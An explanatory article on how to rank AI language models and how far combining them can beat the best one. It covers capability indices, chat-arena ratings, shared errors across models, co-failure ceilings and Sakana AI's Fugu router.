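According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first with 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 165, a two-point lead amounts to about 10 percentage points if the benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope and about 4 if it has WeirdML's.

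Newer versions of the top two models have since taken the lead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these and four other models on actual work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. The index can identify the stronger of two models without showing whether either is good enough for a job.

Several weaknesses come from the data. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their flattering results, so it also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Many of the outside results that Ho and colleagues used came from different test set-ups, so a gap between two models' scores may partly reflect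 differences in the prompts or in the software around the models.

Other weaknesses come from the method itself. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the result, even though no model's answers would change. They also suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well.

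Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these intervals come from modelling assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The objection seems right, but it matters less for picking the best member than for measuring how far ahead it is. If every model had been tested on the same benchmarks, using a differently shaped curve could change the gaps between scores while leaving most of the ranking intact.

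### Rating the tasks themselves

Linking chatbots' results requires some overlap in the tasks they did, and a person who divides work among chatbots produces almost none. An alternative is to describe what each task requires. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate tasks on separate scales for abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Their collection, ADeLe, contains 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, rated on 18 kinds of demand, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

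A language model can assign these ratings by following written rubrics. In *Scales++* (2025), a method for choosing small sets of test questions, GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to 5 on 16 of these scales. Evaluators can then sort a model's results by level. If the model solves nearly all tasks that need level 2 in quantitative reasoning and few that need level 4, its ability on that scale lies between those levels. Microsoft's *ADeLe* presents this as a way to link success or failure on a new task to particular strengths and weaknesses, which an average score cannot do.

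This amounts to the adjustment for difficulty in the opening example, but with labels that don't depend on which models succeeded. The developer could have all 200 tasks rated afterwards and compare X with Y on tasks rated at the same level. The 2025 preprint of the study states that its levels are not specific to any population of models. It also describes a program that uses the ratings to predict whether a model will solve a given item, and reports high predictive power even on new tasks and benchmarks.

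The approach has limits. A language model that misunderstands a task may also misjudge its demands, which would affect every comparison based on that rating. If X received only tasks at level 4 and Y only tasks at level 2, comparing them still requires a guess about how each would do at the other's level. Each model's result is also a profile of up to 18 numbers, so X may be ahead on some and Y on others.

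### When the order depends on the mix of tasks

Such splits occur among the leading models. Epoch AI also calculates the index for single fields. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better on mathematics than on the other benchmarks. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. A combination of chatbots for writing software should therefore have been compared with Fable, even though Astra led overall.

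Astra's successor shows the same pattern on a different test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), a commercial newsletter's report on its own 206-task benchmark, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven fields but calls it bad at software engineering. Earlier data contain a similar split. After removing the general tendency of some models to score higher on everything, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker second pattern, in which Claude models did relatively well at multi-step computer tasks and relatively badly at vision and mathematics. This second pattern was only borderline significant.

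Epoch AI calculated a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. But some of these comparisons span models released years apart, and almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. The correlation is probably lower for models of similar age, such as the chatbots someone might choose among this month.

Even within one field, the best model can differ by task. In the bioengineering study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on multiple-choice questions, at 90%. When the models had to write abstracts for research papers, two small and inexpensive models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did best. The abstracts were scored by their similarity to the papers' original abstracts, which may reward a conventional summary over a better one.

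*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on four sets of medical questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus led or tied for the lead on three sets, and GPT-5.6 Luna led on the fourth by 89.1% to 87.8%, a difference of about four questions out of 303. Without the answer choices, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models specialized in medicine lost the most. So the answer format can affect the ranking. It also affects how often models make the same mistakes.

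Anyone who wants a single ranking has to combine such results, usually by averaging scores or ranks. Averaging scores gives more influence to tasks on which the scores are spread out. If one task has scores from 20% to 80% and another from 88% to 92%, the first almost entirely determines the ranking. Averaging ranks avoids this problem, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. Suppose X beats Y on three tasks and loses to it on two, so X ranks higher. If a third model, Z, places between them on the two tasks Y wins and last on the other three, Y moves ahead of X.

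| | Rank on tasks 1 to 3 | Rank on tasks 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, before Z joins | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Y, before Z joins | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| X, after Z joins | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Y, after Z joins | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Z | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

Y now leads, although no score of X or Y has changed and Z loses to Y on every task.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can always respect a unanimous preference, order any two candidates without regard to the others, and keep a single voter from deciding everything. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Across seven collections of tasks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks, they found that the more the tasks differed in how they ranked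 the models, the more easily irrelevant changes upset the overall ranking. A broad test is therefore likely to give a less stable ranking than a narrow one.

The ECI can have a milder form of this problem. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so adding a new model can slightly shift the scores of others whose own results haven't changed. Two indices can also disagree because their weightings differ. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (2026), GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 and cost about 40% as much per task, whereas on the ECI Astra scored two points higher. The cost may matter more than either result to a buyer with a fixed budget.

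### Votes on chat arenas

Chat arenas avoid the selection problem in one respect, because visitors vote on two answers to the same question. Neither model can look good merely by receiving easier questions than its opponent. The Chatbot Arena turns the votes into ratings with a formula much like the one for test questions, except that a rival takes the place of the question:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_X − r_Y))),

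where r_X and r_Y are the ratings. The arena then stretches the scale so that it resembles chess ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, leaving ties aside.

One rating per model cannot represent every set of votes. If visitors prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by 60% to 40%, all three models receive the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts an even split in every pairing. The ratings also depend on who visits and what they ask. For example, a large group of programmers would raise the ratings of models that write good code.

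A larger difficulty is that people vote for the answer they prefer, which may not be the correct one. A tenant who asks two models about a deposit may not know which answer is legally correct, and may vote for the longer or better organized one. The ratings are useful for predicting which chatbot people will like, but they are weaker evidence of which one is correct.

The arena's rules have also drawn criticism. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. It also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, which could help a company tune its models to visitors' tastes. Several of the authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

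Picking the best of many ratings inflates the reported rating, even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

The arena's operators replied that any company could submit several versions, and that a company that chose to test more gained no unfair advantage. They called the critics' simulation of the selection effect flawed. They also objected that the experiment on training with arena data had measured gains on a fixed test judged by a model, not by human votes.

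Who is right in the dispute over private testing depends largely on how much the versions differ. If some are better than others, the company has found the one people prefer, as the operators maintain, but if they are nearly equal, it has mostly found the one whose rating luck raised the most. New votes on the chosen version would help show which happened, because a rating raised by luck should fall.

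## How far a set of models can exceed its best member

Even when it is clear which model is best, the others may correctly answer questions it gets wrong. How much they could add depends more on which questions they get right than on how many. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer the same ten yes/no questions.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
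| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 6 |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 6 |
| Majority | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 6 |
| At least one right | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 9 |

A is the best single member, with 7 out of 10. A majority vote scores only 6, because two wrong models outvote the right one on questions 7, 8 and 9. Someone who always knew which model to believe would take A's answer on question 7, B's on question 8 and C's on question 9, and score 9 out of 10. This is the oracle score, the share of questions that at least one member gets right. Nobody can score 10 by choosing among these answers, because all three models are wrong on question 10. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions that every member gets wrong, which is 0.1 here.

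Any method that hands in one member's answer must be wrong whenever every member is wrong. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − β, and perfect choice reaches exactly that. If the best member gets a share w of the questions wrong, its own accuracy is 1 − w, so

possible gain = (1 − β) − (1 − w) = w − β.

In the table this is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which corresponds to questions 8 and 9.

The ceiling holds for routers, votes and the tenant who picks one of three replies about the deposit, but not for synthesis, because a model that reads several answers can write a different one. On question 10, a synthesizer that rejected the unanimous answer would be right. The ceiling also doesn't hold for products in which models revise their answers after seeing one another's, unless β is measured on the revised answers.

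Adding a model can lower β but never raise it. A fourth model would raise the ceiling in the table if it answered question 10 correctly, even if it got every other question wrong. The oracle score is therefore easy to inflate. A program that always gave the opposite of A's answer would bring the score to 100%, even though it contains no knowledge of the subject.

### Measurements on 67 models

The ceiling was familiar from older work on combining classifiers. Chen (2026) measured it on commercial models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, starting with a pool of 15. On a mixture of fairly easy tests, the best model scored 92.3% and all 15 failed together on 3.3% of the questions (the co-failure rate), which left a possible gain of 4.4 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge, the best model scored 85.0% and the co-failure rate was 3.0%, so the possible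 gain was 12 points. The co-failure rates were almost equal, so the possible gain was larger on MMLU-Pro mainly because the best model scored lower.

Chen then enlarged the pool to 67 models from 21 providers. They ranged from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models in June 2026, to small models that anyone can download. Chen left out "thinking" variants, which reason at length before they answer, because limits on answer length would have complicated the grading. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are out of date, but the arithmetic that connects them still holds.

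The main results come from three sets of hard questions. One, MATH-500, contains competition mathematics problems, which a program graded by comparing each final answer with the key. Another, GPQA Diamond, contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, which the program graded by finding the letter the model chose. An earlier version of the program got the score of one verbose model, Llama 4 Maverick, wrong by 26 points, so Chen regraded every answer.

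The third set came from programming contests. Chen ran each model's Python program on hidden tests and allowed three times the official time limit, which is meant for a faster language. Chen kept only the 63 of 140 problems for which a known correct solution passed the same tests, so any problem that every model failed was still solvable under the rules.

| | MATH-500 | Programming contests | GPQA Diamond, multiple choice |
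|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Best single member | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| Oracle score | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Possible gain, in points | 11.2 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Questions all models missed | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Co-failure rate β | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| 95% interval for β | 3.0% to 8.1% | 2.6% to 17.6% | 0% to about 3% |

The possible gain of 9.6 points on the programming problems amounts to only six problems, and β is based on only five. Given the interval for β, the ceiling for problems of this kind could be anywhere from about 82% to 97%. Chen also picked the best model by its score on these same questions, which tends to inflate that score, as on the chat arena, so the possible gain over the truly best model may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

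A company can use this method before it builds anything. It collects a sample of typical questions, has every candidate model answer them, marks the answers and counts the questions that all of them missed. For MATH-500, the lower end of the interval for β is 3.0%, so choosing among these models' answers could reach at most 97.0%, or 13.4 points above the best member's 83.6%. If such a gain would not cover the cost of the extra calls, the company has no reason to look for a better way of choosing. Even if it would, the company may not achieve the gain, because the right answer can be hard to pick out. Chen's routers captured almost none of the possible gain on the one set of questions where Chen tried them.

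### Removing the answer options

For every GPQA question, at least one of the 52 models gave the right answer. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, because the questions are multiple choice. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is 0.75⁵², or about 3 in 10 million. Real models don't guess independently, and usually don't guess at all, but a large enough pool will still usually contain a lucky answer. A router can't predict which model will guess right. Chen treats the whole 15.4-point gain on GPQA as disagreement that a better method might resolve, which is probably too optimistic.

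In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, a majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. These results fall in the same order as those in the ten-question table. The paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer and that voting fails to bring it out. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so 98.4% is weak evidence that any of them knew the answer.

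To find out how much the multiple-choice format matters, Chen removed the options from the GPQA questions and asked 18 models to answer in their own words. A program can't reliably grade such answers, so five language models judged whether each one matched the reference answer. The majority decided, ties counted as wrong, and no judge graded its own answers. All 18 models were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions for which every model gave a usable answer, which gives a β of 12.7%, with an interval from 6.2% to 22.0%.

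The figure depends on how strict the judging is. β falls to 3.8% (three questions) if one favourable judge out of five is enough, and rises to 24.1% (19 questions) if all five must agree that an answer is right. Chen had to leave out 51 of the 130 questions because at least one model ran out of space or refused to answer. The models that did answer those questions did much worse on them than on the others, so including them would probably have raised β.

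Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%. Nananukul and Kejriwal saw a larger fall when they removed the options from medical questions. Options allow lucky guesses, but they also let a model rule out implausible answers or work backwards from the choices. Chen concludes that the format, not the subject, determines how often all the models fail. Removing the options does seem to raise that rate, since the questions stayed the same, but the size of the effect is less certain because the rate of zero came from 52 models and the 12.7% from 18, and a larger pool leaves fewer questions that every model misses.

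Most people ask chatbots questions without listing possible answers, so the free-response figure is the better guide for them. Judging by that figure, several models will fail on the same question more often than they do on multiple-choice tests.

### What the correlation between pairs leaves out

Researchers more often report how strongly the errors of two models are correlated, averaged over all pairs. For two models, this number is enough. If A misses a share p of the questions, B misses a share q, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then, in the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for false statements that two models both accept,

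share both miss = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

In the ten-question table, A misses 0.3 of the questions, B misses 0.4, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.36. The formula puts the share they both miss at 0.12 + 0.36 × 0.22, or about 0.2, which matches the table, where both miss questions 9 and 10.

Two trios of models can have the same figures for every pair but different co-failure rates. Chen proves this with a four-question example. The table shows two imagined trios and lists which of the models X, Y and Z get each question wrong in each trio.

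| Question | Wrong in trio 1 | Wrong in trio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

In both trios, each model misses two questions, and each pair misses exactly one question together. This is the overlap expected by chance, so the correlation between every pair is zero. Yet β is zero in trio 1 and 25% in trio 2. No calculation from the pairwise results could reveal this difference, because those results are the same in both trios.

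The example also shows that the ceiling is a poor guide to how well voting works. In trio 1, a majority vote gets only question 1 right, or 25%, although perfect choice would reach 100%. In trio 2, it gets three questions right, or 75%, which is also that trio's ceiling.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how real models fail. Chen tested a common assumption, called a Gaussian copula, that each question has a hidden difficulty affecting all models, that luck also affects each model separately, and that both follow bell curves. Chen fitted the strength of the shared part to how pairs of models fail together, then used it to predict how often all 67 models fail on the same question. For MATH-500, the prediction was 2.1%, but the observed rate was 5.2%, about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Giving every pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. On the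 programming problems, the observed rate was 3.1 times the prediction. Chen withdrew an earlier estimate of a 32-fold gap on MATH-500 because it was based on the wrong kind of correlation.

Chen's explanation is that all the models fail on the same small share of questions. If that share is 5%, and each model independently misses 20% of the rest, then three models all fail on 5.8% of questions and ten models on 5.0%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%. Under the bell-curve assumption, the predicted rate instead keeps falling towards zero as models are added. This fits the finding that the prediction was accurate for two models and got steadily worse as Chen drew larger groups from the pool.

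Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, used almost the same tool but came to a different conclusion, judging the bell-curve model appropriate. They turned medical exam questions into 8,366 yes/no questions by asking whether a given answer was correct, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. They fitted the bell-curve model to pairs drawn from 12 language models, then compared its predictions with how many language models were wrong at once. The predicted and actual distributions matched closely, including in how rarely nine or more language models failed together.

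The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. Chen's gap grew with the size of the pool, and 12 models is a small pool. Size can't be the only reason, though, since the gap on programming problems appeared with 18 models. Question format probably matters too. Turkmen and colleagues used yes/no questions, and Chen found no group of questions that every model missed when GPQA included answer options. Turkmen and colleagues also compared whole distributions by eye, which is a less strict test than checking the frequency of the rarest case, failure by every model.

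The more interesting disagreement concerns what limits a combination. Turkmen and colleagues derive an error floor for an unlimited number of equally accurate and equally correlated models:

floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ).

Here α is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, and Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.55, the average in their medical data, even the best possible way of combining the models' yes/no answers would be wrong about 13% of the time. Under the same assumptions, however, β goes to zero, because in an unlimited pool some model is always right. In their account, the obstacle is identifying which model is right, whereas Chen attributes the obstacle in mathematics partly to problems that no model gets right.

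Both accounts imply that adding similar models soon stops helping, and the gains Turkmen and colleagues measured were small. When they chose five models for the new information each one added, the error on the medical questions was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone had an error of 16.9% in one of the runs.

### Why models fail together

The simplest explanation for models making the same errors is that most large models learn from much of the same public text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large training datasets often contain many factual errors and that models can reproduce them. Two companies that never exchange anything can therefore teach their models the same falsehood. Later training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions.

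Direct evidence comes from much simpler programs. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained several small predictors on loan and census records, using either the same examples for all of them or a separate sample for each from the same source. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, but predictors that shared examples generally failed the same people more often. To measure this, they divided the rate at which all the predictors failed together by the rate that independent errors would produce. In the ten-question table, independent errors would make all three models wrong on 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 4.8% of questions, so the actual rate of 10% is about twice as high.

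Bommasani and colleagues got mixed results when they tested shared models rather than shared data. Image classifiers built on one large pretrained model failed together less often than classifiers trained from scratch on the image set alone. The researchers suspect that the large model's broader training kept the classifiers from picking up quirks of that image set. Sharing a component can therefore make errors more or less alike, depending on what the shared component replaces.

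*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison for language models. It measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, against about 13% by chance. On the Colombian law questions, models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

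These figures measure something narrower than β, which counts a question even if every model gives a different wrong answer. The difference matters for voting, since a wrong answer wins only if enough models agree on it.

Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models alike. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement on errors by about 7 points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced any connection.

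Choosing models from different companies should therefore help, but perhaps less than people expect. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same statements, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false statements, only slightly less than the 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another kind of classifier, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. This is because part of the overlap in the formula for two models comes from the error rates themselves, and a more different partner may also be less accurate.

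Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. The best models may be converging, or the overlap may reflect the kind of questions that good models still get wrong. Experts found fault with most of the hardest questions in the bioengineering study by Ye and colleagues, and if the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Faulty questions may explain some of the measured co-failure, although Chen's check with known correct solutions makes this less likely for the programming problems.

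Similar training methods are a third possible cause, with weaker evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as reasons, but doesn't test them separately. Forecasting errors also tend to be correlated however the models were made, because the forecasts are all compared with the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always say 50%, for example, have perfectly correlated errors.

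Sometimes one version of a question causes most of the failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave 18 models, including a version of Gemini 4, groups of four prompts that set similar tasks. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. The models failed 78 of 108 attempts at that prompt but only 11 attempts at the other three combined, so they evidently didn't all lack the skill. In a case like this, rephrasing the question might help more than asking another model.

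### Similar answers to open questions

Many requests have no right answer, and several chatbots may respond to them with the same ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models open-ended requests and compared the answers using a program that scores how close two texts are in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, a DeepSeek model and GPT-4o produced some of the same phrases word for word. The researchers mention shared data sources and training on text written by other models as possible causes, but say the exact causes are unclear because companies keep their training methods secret.

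Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study compared these scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is naturally low. They looked instead at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study collected human answers, so it is unknown whether people would give more varied ones. Still, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river.

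Similarity of this kind is a poor guide to whether models make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by compressing their responses together and separately. Two texts share patterns if they take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They subtracted the part of this measure that length and the mix of characters would explain, then looked at the models' wrong answers on ten other sets of tests.

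Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten (an average rank correlation of −0.22). Once the researchers controlled for differences in writing, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers. Groups of five models chosen to write differently gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups of similar ability. The method needs no marked answers, so a buyer could use it to choose models before testing them, though the effect is modest.

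### People whom every system fails

Average accuracy conceals how co-failure affects people. Someone whose speech one program can't recognize can try another, but switching doesn't help if every program fails on their voice. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) raised a similar concern that employers and lenders who all rely on one algorithm may all reject the same applicant.

Using different models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have been left out (0.75²⁰). Random ranking is a demanding standard, however, because firms that correctly recognized the same weak applicants would also all reject them.

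*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) covers commercial services that recognize speech, facial expressions or the tone of a text, using eleven datasets with three services for each. These services are older and narrower than chatbots. The share of cases in which all three failed was often about half the error rate of the best one. For spoken digits, the best service was wrong on 21.7% of recordings and all three were wrong on 12.9%, so combining them could have raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7%.

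They also followed the services from 2020 to 2022. When one service improved, on average only 10% of its improvements were on cases that both of the others had got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. If the service that improves is already the best of the three, w falls while β hardly changes, so there is less to gain from combining them.

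## Sending each question to one chosen model

The simplest way to use several models is to pick one to answer each question. The common methods must make this choice before all the answers are available, and they differ in the information they require to make it.

A person who sends programming to Claude and spreadsheets to Gemini follows a rule of thumb that requires knowing only the type of task and which model usually does best at it. A trained router tries to be more precise by estimating, from the text of the question, each model's chance of getting it right. It needs a record of which models succeeded on many earlier questions, and the new question's wording has to contain some clue about which models will answer it correctly.

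A cascade sends every question to a cheap model first, then passes the question to a stronger model if confidence in the first answer is low. It therefore has one answer to use when deciding whether to pass the question on. It needs a confidence score that is usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and a stronger model that does better than the cheap one on the questions it receives.

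### How Fugu picks a model

Sakana Fugu comes in two versions (Sakana AI, *Sakana Fugu Technical Report*, 2026). The basic version, Fugu, is a router, while Fugu-Ultra plans work for several models.

A language model turns the text it receives into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and normally uses it to choose the next word. Fugu instead passes the hidden state to a small added component, the selection head, which converts it into one score for each model in the pool. Fugu uses these scores to choose which model receives the request. Choosing takes little time because Fugu doesn't write any text itself.

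To train the head, Sakana AI collected questions with known answers and had every model in the pool, or "worker", attempt each one several times. The share of successful attempts by worker j on question i is r(i, j). A formula called softmax turns these shares into target probabilities:

p(i, j) = exp(r(i, j) / τ) / Σₖ exp(r(i, k) / τ).

The sum runs over all the workers, and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the target favours the best one. Suppose workers A, B and C each try a question four times, and A solves it four times, B three times and C never. With τ at 0.5, their targets are 57%, 35% and 8%. With τ at 0.1, they are 92%, 8% and almost zero. Training Fugu to name only the winner would treat B the same as C, even though B solved the question in three of its four attempts.

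The loss measures how far Fugu's own probabilities, π(i, j), are from the targets. For one question it is

Σⱼ p(i, j) ln(p(i, j) / π(i, j)),

and training lowers the average over all questions. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. With the targets of 57%, 35% and 8%, it is 0.21 if Fugu gives each worker a third, and 0.99 if Fugu swaps the probabilities of A and C. Training changes only the head and a small set of scaling factors inside the language model.

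Single questions don't show how well a worker edits files or recovers from a failed test, so for a second stage of training, Sakana AI built longer tasks from sessions with coding assistants. Fugu picks a worker at every turn, but the only score is whether the task is completed, so it is hard to tell which choices helped.

An evolutionary method avoids that problem. It makes a batch of randomly altered copies of Fugu's trainable numbers and tests each copy on the tasks repeatedly. It then averages the most successful copies, giving more weight to the better ones, and starts the next batch from the result. It needs only the success rate of each copy. Sakana AI found this more stable on such tasks than continuing the first kind of training.

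Choosing a model again at every turn also lets more than one model work on a task. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Fugu alternated between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using Opus at critical points in debugging. The ceiling on choosing among finished answers doesn't apply to a result that two models built together.

Fugu-Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps in ordinary language. Each step names a subtask, a worker, and the earlier results that worker may see. In training, a plan earned nothing if software couldn't read it, half a point if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and a full point if it led to the right answer. Workers don't see each other's actions unless the plan allows it, because otherwise they tend to follow whatever the first one did. These plans can include checking and merging answers, so Fugu-Ultra's scores are weak evidence of how well routing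 works alone.

### Fugu's scores against its own pool

For each benchmark, the table compares both versions with the model that scored highest in June 2026 among three leading pool members (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5).

| Benchmark | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Bench Pro (software repair) | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.2 | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT) |
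| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 92.9 | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | 87.8 | 90.8 | 88.4 (GPT) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 85.1 | 86.6 | 84.2 (Opus) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 60.1 | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini) |
| τ³ Banking (customer dialogue) | 21.7 | 20.6 | 20.6 (Opus and GPT) |
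| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 74.7 | 73.3 | 74.3 (GPT) |
| MRCRv2 (retrieval from long texts) | 86.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT) |

Fugu beat the best of the three on seven benchmarks and trailed on four. Fugu-Ultra won seven, tied one and lost three. Some of the leads are tiny. The 1.2-point lead on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, amounts to two or three questions.

These figures come from Sakana AI, which sells Fugu, and most rows compare results from different test set-ups. The launch announcement says that the other models' scores come from their developers, but the technical report shows that some come from independent leaderboards. It also shows that Sakana AI reran rival models only on LiveCodeBench Pro, except for Opus, which it also reran on CharXiv. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Fugu lost by 0.6 points and Fugu-Ultra won by 2.4.

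Fugu's largest lead, 4.4 points, is on the ordinary LiveCodeBench. Before that test, Sakana AI fixed a fault in its testing software that made some valid programs fail, but it took the rivals' scores from another company's leaderboard. If that company's software had a similar fault, part of the lead comes from the fault rather than from routing. Differences in set-up could also explain Fugu's ten-point deficit on SWE Bench Pro. Fugu may have picked Opus too rarely, or Anthropic may have obtained the score of 69.2 with software better suited to Opus.

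Averaging the eleven scores is crude because the benchmarks measure different things, but it allows a comparison between Fugu and simpler ways of choosing a model. Fugu averages 71.9, a little above GPT-5.5, which has the highest average of the three models at 70.5. Using the best of the three on each benchmark would give an average of 72.8, a little above Fugu, but would require knowing the results in advance. Fugu-Ultra averages 74.4, which is higher than all of these.

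An earlier test version of the router, fugu-mini, did worse. It scored about two points below the best model in the pool on all three benchmarks for which Sakana AI published its results.

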